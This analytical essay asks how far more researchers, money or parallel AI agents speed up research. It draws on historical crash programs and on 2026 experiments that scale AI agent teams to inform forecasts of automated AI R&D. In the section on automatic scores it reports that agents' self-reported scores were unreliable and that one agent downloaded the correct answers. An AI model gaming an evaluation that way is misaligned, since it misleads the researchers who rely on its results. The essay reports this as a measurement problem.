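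Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) extends an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on parallel R&D. An air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared different numbers of prototypes built at the same time. Scherer added the option of building them one after another and stopping at the first good design.

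| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |

The second prototype pays for itself, because it often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. Each later prototype saves less time than the one before. Adding prototypes can't bring the total below 40 months, because building one takes 20 months and finishing a good design takes another 20.

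*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) explains why finishing sooner costs more even when every researcher is equally productive. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. Trying all ten at once takes one period and costs ten units. Trying them one at a time, and stopping at the first success, takes 4.5 periods on average and costs 4.5 units. Ten times the staff therefore finishes 4.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.65.

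If each approach has only a 1% chance of working, the same calculation gives a λ of 0.98, because an early success rarely makes the other attempts unnecessary. A search among many unlikely approaches can therefore be easier to speed up than a search among a few promising ones. But Scherer's basic model assumes that researchers can list the approaches in advance and learn nothing from one that would help with the next. If failures are informative, trying approaches in sequence becomes more attractive. Scherer also warned that teams within one organization tend to pursue the approach their leaders favour, so ten parallel projects may amount to fewer than ten separate attempts.

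Measurements of real time-cost curves are rare, because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. In a chapter of *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analysed the curves for 29 new products and what determined how steeply cost rose as time fell. In a 1989 review of such studies, Samuel Graves estimated that each 1% cut in time usually raised cost by 1% to 2%.

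These figures imply a value of λ. Suppose a project has to raise technology from one fixed level to another. In the idea production function, that takes a fixed amount of L^λ × T, where L is the number of staff and T is the time. If cost is staff multiplied by time, then

cost is proportional to T^(1 − 1/λ)

A 1% cut in time therefore raises cost by about (1/λ − 1)%. The other exponent, β, drops out because the fast and slow versions of the project start and finish at the same levels of technology. If the 1% cut raises cost by 1%, λ is 0.5, and if it raises cost by 2%, λ is 0.33. These values are close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for the Stockfish chess engine. However, much of the evidence on cost increases consists of managers' guesses about what another schedule would have cost.

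Some people with experience of large projects have denied that going faster costs more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point about very slow projects, where money keeps going to buildings and managers while little gets done.

The best-known warning that adding staff can delay a project is in Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people who know the work, and every extra person increases the number of pairs who may need to coordinate. Going from ten people to 15 raises that number from 45 to 105.

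Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager adds five more. For the first month, the newcomers contribute nothing and five of the original ten do nothing but train them. The team then has 15 programmer-months of work left and 15 programmers, so the work still takes two months in total, or longer if anyone has to spend time redividing the tasks. With six months of work left, the same five recruits would have cut the remaining time to about 4.7 months. Brooks's law is therefore about adding people late, and doesn't mean that a project that starts out large must be slow.

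### Six programs compared

The table includes four programs that reached their main goal and two that did not.

| Program | What people knew at the start | Peak resources | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to build an atomic bomb | Fission, and roughly how much uranium a bomb needed | 125,310 workers | 3.5 years from tentative approval to first test | Success |
| Apollo, to land people on the Moon | Rocketry and orbital mechanics | About 400,000 workers | 8 years from Kennedy's announcement to landing | Success |
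| Operation Warp Speed, to supply Covid-19 vaccines | The virus's genome and the protein to target | Over $10 billion in its first year | 11 months from published genome to first US authorization | Vaccines on time, most doses late |
| War on Cancer, to cure or control cancer | Some effective drugs, but not the genetic causes | Over three times the previous federal budget for cancer research | Some advocates hoped for five years | Missed |
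| Fifth Generation project, to build computers that reason | Logic programming on a small scale | About 100 researchers at its central institute | 10 years | Missed |
| Bun port, to translate a program into another language | The complete working program and its tests | 64 AI agents at once | 11 days | Success |

### The atomic bomb

German chemists discovered fission in 1938. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project* that the US government first funded fission research in February 1940, with $6,000, and moved slowly until the summer of 1941. A British committee then calculated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make a bomb, and thought one could be ready in about two years.

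In May 1942, the scientists in charge could not tell which of four methods for obtaining fissile material was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. They dropped one, the centrifuge, that November. Scherer notes that the project also developed two bomb designs in parallel, one using uranium and the other plutonium. The project eventually combined the competing methods for enriching uranium, using plants that could enrich it only slightly to supply the one that completed the enrichment.

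Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, also overlapped stages that companies normally complete in order. He had full-size factories built without first testing the processes in pilot plants, and his contractors settled their designs before the research was finished. The project saved time at the start this way but lost some of it later. In late 1943, the magnets in the first large uranium-separation unit short-circuited, and Groves had to shut it down. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

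Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, a total that high because so many left and had to be replaced. At most a couple of thousand at a time were at the Los Alamos laboratory and related sites. Most of the rest built and ran factories. The extra workers therefore added much more to industrial capacity than to research, and the bomb still took twice as long as the British committee had expected.

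### The Moon landings

Apollo also consisted largely of building things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, it cost $19.4 billion, including $6.4 billion for Saturn V rockets. In its peak year it took 0.4% of US economic output, the same share as the Manhattan Project.

Separate companies built the rocket stages and the spacecraft at the same time, while astronauts on the smaller Gemini spacecraft practised the docking needed for a Moon landing. NASA also reduced the number of test flights by testing all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first launch, instead of one by one. But each crewed mission depended on the results of the previous one. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned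 the Apollo capsule.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to go from virus sample to approval was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. The first Covid-19 vaccines took 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed that May. It backed six vaccines of three different types and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, which is Nelson's strategy of parallel prototypes on a large scale. (Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorized first, accepted an advance order but paid for its own development.)

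Money could shorten the trials by paying for more volunteers. A trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. Money could not shorten the three or four weeks between doses, or the two months of safety data after the last dose that US regulators required for at least half the volunteers. Manufacturing was slow too, and the program fell far short of its original goal of 300 million doses by January 2021.

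Much of the research had also been done before the genome was sequenced, so counting from that point makes vaccine research look much faster than it was. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and a few years before the pandemic they had worked out how to hold the target protein in the right shape.

### Programs that missed their goals

The US National Cancer Act of 1971 was an attempt to repeat Apollo. Its supporters compared curing cancer to reaching the Moon, and some hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years, but the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991.

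The program's advocates set a date for a cure before anyone understood cancer well enough to plan one. In 1971 biologists did not yet know that cancers arise from changes to the body's own genes that control growth. The evidence came over the following decade, partly from research that the program funded. The money did achieve some results. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s, and cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991.

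Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, had a ten-year budget of around $400 million. The government wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and hold conversations in ordinary language. The project's leaders chose a single approach, logic programming, in which the computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and designed special parallel machines to run it. The researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones. Faster logical inference also did not produce the general abilities the project had promised.

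More money would have let the Japanese researchers build larger machines for the same approach, but they needed other approaches. Training large neural networks, the approach that later worked best, also required computing power that nobody had in the 1980s.

Even a program with known designs can fail for reasons that have little to do with research. The US government spent about $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on energy technology between 1975 and 1980, equal to Apollo's yearly average. Unlike Apollo, the energy program had to develop products that people would buy. The Congressional Research Service points out that the program had several conflicting goals, and that its products had to compete with cheap oil once prices fell in the 1980s.

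### Porting Bun in 11 days

A software project in May 2026 shortened the calendar far more than any of these. Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate all of it into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner, whose employer Anthropic owns Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

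Up to 64 AI agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote a translation, at least two others looked for errors, and another corrected them. Sumner had first spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for the translation and had tried the method on three files. The agents' work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The task was almost ideal for this. The old program served as a complete specification, and its tests, which make over a million checks, worked for either language. An agent could therefore tell whether its code was right without asking anyone.

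Even so, most of the 11 days went on work that was harder to divide, the pattern Amdahl's law describes. Sumner's hourly log shows agents adding about 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first full day, but none of that code worked yet. They then had to sort out parts of the program that depended on each other, which revealed about 16,000 errors. They had to fix those before they could start the program and run its tests. Early on, agents sharing the same files undid each other's work, and the tests later crashed the machine several times.

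The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June, more than six weeks after the work began. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

### Known designs and unknown principles

The cases broadly support a distinction between engineering toward a known design and searching for an unknown principle. In all four successes, people could describe what they wanted to build, break it into parts and tell whether each part worked, while in the two clear failures they could describe only what the result should do.

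Vaccines offer a closer comparison because the type of work is similar. In 1984, the US health secretary Margaret Heckler hoped that a vaccine against HIV would be ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, despite large and sustained funding, none was in use. People usually recover from Covid-19 and develop immunity, so researchers knew what kind of response a vaccine had to produce. HIV mutates rapidly, and almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers also had no successful immune response to copy.

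The distinction between straightforward engineering and a search for an unknown solution is less clear before the outcome is known. The atomic bomb program now looks like straightforward engineering, but the physicist Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely, and in late 1942 the chemical company DuPont thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. In 1944 scientists found that their simple design for a plutonium bomb would not work. They had to search for a solution nobody had, and within a year they had developed a much more difficult design.

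Adding people can speed up a search, and in Scherer's model it helps most when there are many independent long shots to try. In the cancer and Fifth Generation programs, however, none of the approaches people could list in advance would have met the goal in time. Extra staff can test a list faster, but they help less if the right idea depends on a discovery that has yet to be made in another field.

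How much a crash program could speed up AGI therefore depends on whether researchers already know roughly what to build. If AGI mainly requires larger and better-trained versions of existing systems, the successful programs are a reasonable guide, and more funding can bring it considerably sooner. If it requires a principle that nobody has thought of, the cancer program is a better guide. A forecaster who follows Davidson in ignoring what AI systems can do cannot tell which case applies.

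### Why the successes mislead

People who want a large research program tend to cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and seldom mention Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. A fair sample would include every well-funded program with a deadline, but nobody has compiled one.

Governments also tend to launch such programs when success already looks near. In the summer of 1941, Vannevar Bush, who led the American government's war research, was disappointed by two American expert reviews that offered no promise of a bomb soon. He pressed the president for a bigger effort only after seeing the British calculation. If leaders start a crash program only when experts think the goal is about five years away, many programs will finish in about five years even if the extra money makes no difference. Anyone comparing the pace before and after the launch would then wrongly credit the money with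 all of the speed.

Deadlines also affect which approaches a program chooses. The Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge because engineers could not make it reliable in time, but Scherer observes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of enriching uranium for poorer countries. A slower program might have found a cheaper way to make the same material, so what succeeded under pressure is a poor guide to which approaches were best.

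### The λ that each success implies

A rough value of λ follows from comparing each program with a slower one that reached the same goal:

λ = ln(slower time / actual time) / ln(actual staff / slower staff)

For three of the programs, the slower version in the table is a hypothetical one with a tenth of the resources, and its two times are guesses at how long it might have taken. For the vaccine, the guesses are four years, which is how long the mumps vaccine took, and ten years, a common figure for vaccines in general. For Bun, the slower version is Sumner's estimate of three engineers working for a year.

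| Program | Actual time | Slower version | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3.5 years | 7 to 20 years | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Apollo | 8 years | 16 to 40 years | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 11 months | 4 to 10 years | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Bun, one agent counted as one engineer | 11 days | 1 year | 1.1 |
| Bun, one agent counted as ten engineers | 11 days | 1 year | 0.65 |

These figures are weak evidence because they depend on guesses about how long the slower version would have taken. The resources are also mostly things other than researchers, such as construction workers, factories, rockets and, in the Manhattan Project, nearly 15,000 tons of silver that the Treasury lent for magnet coils when copper was short. Crash programs also get the best people, quick decisions and first claim on materials, none of which a field gets just by growing. Selection pushes the estimates up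 further.

A separate problem with the Bun figures is that much of the saving came from faster workers rather than more of them. The agents worked day and night and together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. A value above 1 is therefore a sign that one agent did more than one engineer's work, not that adding workers made each one more productive.

It is still hard to explain all of these cases with a λ of 0, which would mean NASA would have landed on the Moon in July 1969 even with a tenth of the staff. Intense effort does seem to shorten the time needed to reach a goal with a known design, though by much less than in proportion to the people added.

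### Counting a crash program as trials

The log-effort count gives crash programs a great deal of weight. The Manhattan Project had spent $16 million by the end of 1942 and about $1.7 billion by the first test in July 1945, according to monthly figures from an official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. That is 6.7 doublings of cumulative spending in 31 months. In Davidson's ordinary field, where effort doubles every 16 years or so, that many doublings would take more than a century.

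Few people would say that in 1942 the bomb was a century away at an ordinary pace. The count is so high because it includes only $16 million of relevant prior work. If we include earlier nuclear physics, and all the work before 1943 was worth $500 million, the project contained only 2.1 doublings, or about 35 years at an ordinary pace. A sudden surge therefore adds far fewer trials in a field with a long history than in a new one.

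## Experiments with AI agents working in parallel and in sequence

Nobody ran slower versions of the crash programs for comparison, but researchers can make such comparisons with AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model writes code, tests it and decides what to try next. Researchers can give copies of one agent the same problem from the same starting point, as many times as they can afford, and vary the number of copies independently of how long each one runs. People can't start the same problem afresh because they remember the first attempt. Trammell proposed such experiments.

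Keeping the team size fixed also separates the calendar count from the log-effort count, which give the same answer in a steadily growing field. If four agents work throughout, every hour adds the same effort, so the calendar and raw-effort counts both imply equal progress in every hour. The log-effort count implies equal progress with every doubling of total effort, so hours five to eight should add only as much as hours three and four.

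### More hours for the same agents

*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the Chinese company ByteDance, ran five models on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, for at least 12 hours each. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Hours three and four added 6.7 points, and the next four hours added only 4.1.

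Averaged over all tasks, the scores closely followed an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

score = S/(1 + (m/t)^b)

Here t is hours worked, S is the maximum score the model approaches, m is the time needed to get halfway to S, and b sets the steepness. In the middle of the curve, each doubling of time adds about the same number of points, but near S it adds fewer. Scores on individual tasks instead showed long plateaus and sudden jumps.

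These results favor counting doublings over counting hours, but the slowdown has two possible causes. The remaining improvements may be harder to find, which is what β measures, or the agents may be getting worse at looking for them.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested this on a puzzle from a programming contest. They gave four agents that had nearly stopped improving as a team 30 more attempts each. When the agents carried on as before, their best score rose by 1.4%. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution so far and started fresh agents from there, it rose by 9.2%, at about 60% of the cost. Both versions started from the same solution, so the problem was equally hard for both. The old agents had been making smaller and smaller changes to their own work. There were only three repeats and the gains varied widely, but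 an estimate of β based on the original slowdown would probably have been much too high.

The puzzle also got harder. In longer runs, the team's average score rose by 11.2% after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. If the four rounds took equal effort, the first doubling of effort raised the score by 11.2% and the second by 6.6%. Tan and colleagues expected the gains to shrink, because most of their tasks have a best possible score.

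People seem to slow down later than agents do. In a 2024 benchmark, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with 61 experts on seven machine-learning problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead when both had eight. The models have improved greatly since, but *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) still found that in longer contests, agents levelled off within runs of up to 72 hours, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

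### More agents working separately

The simplest way to use more agents is to run them separately and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a small model on each of 12 tasks, for 12 hours per copy. Twenty copies produced 60% to 94% of the improvement from all 100, and 50 copies produced 81% to 100%.

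They explain this with a simple model. Suppose that agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N scores is then

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is roughly √(2 ln N) when N is large. The exact value is 1.87 for 20 agents and 2.51 for 100, so 20 agents should bring 74% of the gain from 100, which is well inside the measured range. Getting twice the gain of 100 agents would take around two million.

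That growth is even slower than logarithmic, but it doesn't rule out the raw-effort count. Each copy works independently and has the same chance of reaching any particular score. If that chance is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will reach it. Growth flattens because far fewer copies reach each further point. As in Kortum's model of random search, the raw-effort count would be right for a goal at a fixed and known level.

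The bell curve also matters because output among human researchers has a much heavier tail, so a larger field is more likely to include someone far better than the rest. Copies of one model differ only by luck, and even different models may not differ much in their ideas. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a problem in language-model training. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Trammell points out that a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

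### Agents that share their results

Running agents in parallel helps more when they can build on each other's work. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on 30 past machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own processor and could start from any solution in a shared pool. The table gives the average percentage of human competitors that the agents beat, with a standard error of three to four percentage points.

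| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did as well in three hours as one did in 24, an eightfold speedup from four times as many agents, or a λ of 1.5. Going from four agents to eight helped much less. At three hours, adding the four extra agents raised the score about as much as running the first four one and a half times as long, which is a λ of about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.2 at 24 hours, and by 72 hours there was no gain. These values are rough because the differences behind them are small. The eight agents that didn't share ended up barely ahead of one agent working alone.

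Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to runs with one, two, four and eight agents:

score = 100 × g/(1 + g)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the number of hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. The formula gives diminishing returns to both agents and time, which is evidence against counting either calendar years or raw effort. It also seems to support Davidson's second definition of a trial, which uses the logarithm of each year's workforce, but eight agents are too few to establish that the relationship is logarithmic. Between one agent and eight, g roughly doubles, as it also would if it were proportional to N^0.35. With 1,000 agents, g would be about five times its one-agent value under the logarithm and more than 11 times under the power law.

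Larger teams can even do worse. Wang and colleagues let agents post notes on a shared forum and compared ways of organizing 100 of them. Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. On a task that required writing a long computer-checked proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where it was tried. It also did worse than a team of 64, so λ was below 0 over that range.

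Copying seems to be the main reason. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team, but it leads a large one to settle on a single approach. In the biggest teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest posts, and there were at most five runs of each team size. Teams did worse with one agent in charge, because the others had to wait for instructions. A research field is more like many small teams than one large one, so these results don't imply that a field of 100 people would do worse if it added more.

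### Dividing a fixed budget

The idea production function implies that if λ is below 1, a fixed budget of effort achieves the most when one agent works for as long as possible. If λ is 1, it makes no difference how the budget is split between more agents and more time.

In *SWARMRESEARCH*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) divided 60 attempts among AI agents in five ways, from five agents making 12 attempts each to 30 agents making two each. The agents could see each other's earlier solutions. Across five optimization tasks, the best number of agents was five once, 10 once, 15 once, 20 twice and never 30. An agent that chose which solutions to pursue further as it went beat the best fixed division on four of the five tasks.

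No single λ fits this pattern, because λ would have to be above 1 for small teams and below 1 for large ones. Virk and colleagues explain that agents working in long sequences keep refining one approach and miss better ones, while teams with very many parallel agents have too few rounds to develop what they find. The shortage of rounds is a problem of serial depth, which is a reason to count research cycles. The tendency to keep refining one approach has more to do with how agents search than with how research works.

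Other comparisons give mixed results on whether long sessions are worthwhile. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points on 17 tasks when it worked for 12 hours without a break, but 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, extending an agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for six hours, at the same cost as one agent working for 12, scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for six.

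The likely explanation is that sessions can be too short as well as too long. *When Agents Slow Down* found a best session length on a packing puzzle by stopping each session once starting a new one would bring a larger gain. With the same total budget, sessions of that length beat both one long session and ten short ones. On the usual chess rating formula, the margins correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. An agent has to work in sequence for a while to make progress, but after that it does better to hand over to others.

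Hambardzumyan and colleagues' formula gives a similar rule for larger budgets, in which the best number of agents and the best running time both rise with the square root of the budget. With 24 processor-hours, the best split is four agents working for six hours. With 2,400, it is 36 agents working for 67 hours. A team of 36 is well beyond the sizes they tested, but if the rule holds at that scale, even a laboratory that could hire without limit should spend part of any budget increase on longer running time.

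### People and agents on the same problem

The NanoGPT contest allows a rare comparison of human and agent effort. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

The contributors did not record their hours. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, had taken them about 142 hours. An AI model also estimated the effort behind every improvement from the code and discussions. Its estimates were lower than the contributors', and scaling them up to match gives about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

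The effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. With λ = 1, doubling A multiplies that effort by 2^β, so β is about 0 here. This is the most direct support for the raw-effort count among the estimates from real research so far.

It is weak support, however. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for computer chips, the effort required would have risen by only 15% over this stretch, far too little to notice in estimates this rough. The researchers who made the estimates doubt that the effort required would stay constant over a wider range. The contributors also said that their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer, and these changes may have cancelled out. The estimates also leave out around 500 further hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about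 the contest.

Earlier in the contest, a 1% gain cost only about $200. Most of those gains came from methods that other people had already developed, so the $200 excludes much of the effort behind them. Someone who compared the two figures without accounting for this would conclude that progress had become 12 times as expensive.

Agents had a different pattern of returns on the same problem. Researchers gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of processors, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. The two oldest achieved nothing that held up when the researchers reran it. For the newer ones, gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending. The best, Opus 4.8, finished about 1.5% ahead, when $10,000 of human work would have brought about 4%. Its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same gain, was about $3,300. (The agents ran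 experiments wastefully, but cheaper experiments would probably not have raised their final speedup much.)

The problem was no harder for the agents than for the people, so the agents' falling returns can't measure β. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that returns fall because agents can reach only some of the available improvements, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. On this account, a new model quickly finds all the improvements within its reach, and further spending on it then achieves little until a better model arrives. In *EdgeBench*, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored higher after four hours than its predecessor GPT-5.4 did after 12.

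If that is right, a forecaster shouldn't add agent-hours to human researcher-years at a fixed conversion rate, because the first thousand hours of a new model's work on a problem may be worth many trials and the next thousand hardly any.

More recent models have kept improving for longer. Prime Intellect used another version of the contest, in which the aim is to train the model in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of this gap in its first day and 82% in just under nine days. The later days together added about as much as the first, whereas progress proportional to calendar time would have added nearly eight times as much. This is a single run, which Prime Intellect continued because it had started well, and two runs of the same model typically differed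 by about 8% of the gap after a day.

The best runs also show why some of this work has to happen in order. After Claude Opus 5 changed other parts of its method, it retuned a setting it had tuned earlier, and the new value gave it a record. More agents could not have found that result on the first day, because it depended on changes made later.

### Automatic scores and short experiments

All of these experiments use tasks that a computer can score, and the returns to extra effort depend heavily on that. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also let eight agents report their own scores. The agents then beat 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of work brought no improvement. When every solution was scored on the same hidden tests, the agents beat 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. The self-reported scores were unreliable and had led the agents to keep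 solutions that were lucky or faulty.

Scores can also rise without any research progress. On a second set of 20 tasks, the same system beat the best published result 11 times, but the researchers read the code and found problems with five of these results. In one case, the agent had downloaded the correct answers. Much of AI research has no automatic score, so a larger field may spend much of its extra effort checking which results are real.

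The tasks are also small, so no single step takes long. The longest run lasted less than nine days, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues stopped any program after nine hours. AI companies spend months training their largest models, and some ideas show their benefit only at that scale. Fixed delays like these are the main reason to count calendar time, and experiments that exclude them can't show how much they would slow a larger field.

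## What AI researchers and laboratory records say about bottlenecks

Evidence on what slows research at the companies that train the largest models has to come from people who have worked there and the few figures the companies publish.

### What researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, covered how AI systems might take over AI research and what could prevent it. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

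Field read the transcripts, tagged each limit that an interviewee mentioned, and grouped similar tags. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Nobody else repeated the tagging, so it is unclear how far a second reader would have agreed. Interviewees who didn't mention computing power may still think it matters. Those who mentioned it disagreed about whether companies could overcome the shortage by building more. One company researcher instead called human time "a very key constraint on progress".

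Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI systems. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, adding researchers who only produce more ideas will help little unless the field can also test more ideas.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The five guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

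If research consisted only of thinking, the extra speed alone would make progress 30 times as fast. The guesses are lower because most of the five expected experiments to take up the time. If a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, the exponent is 0.10 to 0.44. This is close to published estimates of λ, although this exponent reflects both faster researchers and more of them.

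The five also said that faster coding would allow many more small experiments, which mostly take coding time. But small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only in large models. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers, for example, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3. Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

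### Too few chips or too little time

People use "compute bottleneck" to mean either a shortage of computing power or a delay that more computing power can't shorten. An experiment that needs 1,000 processor-days takes 100 days on ten processors and ten days on 100. If more processors shorten the wait, a forecaster should count them as part of the field's effort. But the steps of a training run must happen in order, so beyond a certain number of processors, adding more no longer speeds it up. Only the time that remains at that point is a reason to count years or research cycles.

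Most research computing goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and the final training of released models took the other 10%. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open model OLMo 3 are similar. At that ratio, a company could run nine experiments that each use as much computing as all its final training, or 900 that each use a hundredth as much. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of experiment sizes they choose.

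Companies rarely publish how long their experiments last, but the length of some final runs is known. Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 model in late 2024, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.66 million processor-hours. That is about 54 days on 2,048 processors, so a team could do at most six or seven such runs a year, one after another. An experiment using a hundredth as much computation would take about 13 hours on the same machines.

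### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organization, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at public prices. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing that this figure was near zero in February and about $150 in June.

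If a day of an agent's work equalled a day of a researcher's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone. With an exponent of 0.4 on effort, progress would be about 76% faster. But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and even when they completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once on more than half of them.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from agents. The experiments could also have become smaller. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures. It thinks the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law implies, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

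### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Adding researchers will speed up progress even when chips are scarce if researchers can make up for a lack of computing by designing better experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each taxi on the road.

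Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ sets the weight of computing. The table shows how much F rises when γ is 0.5, labour increases from 1 and computing stays at 1.

| σ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
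|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

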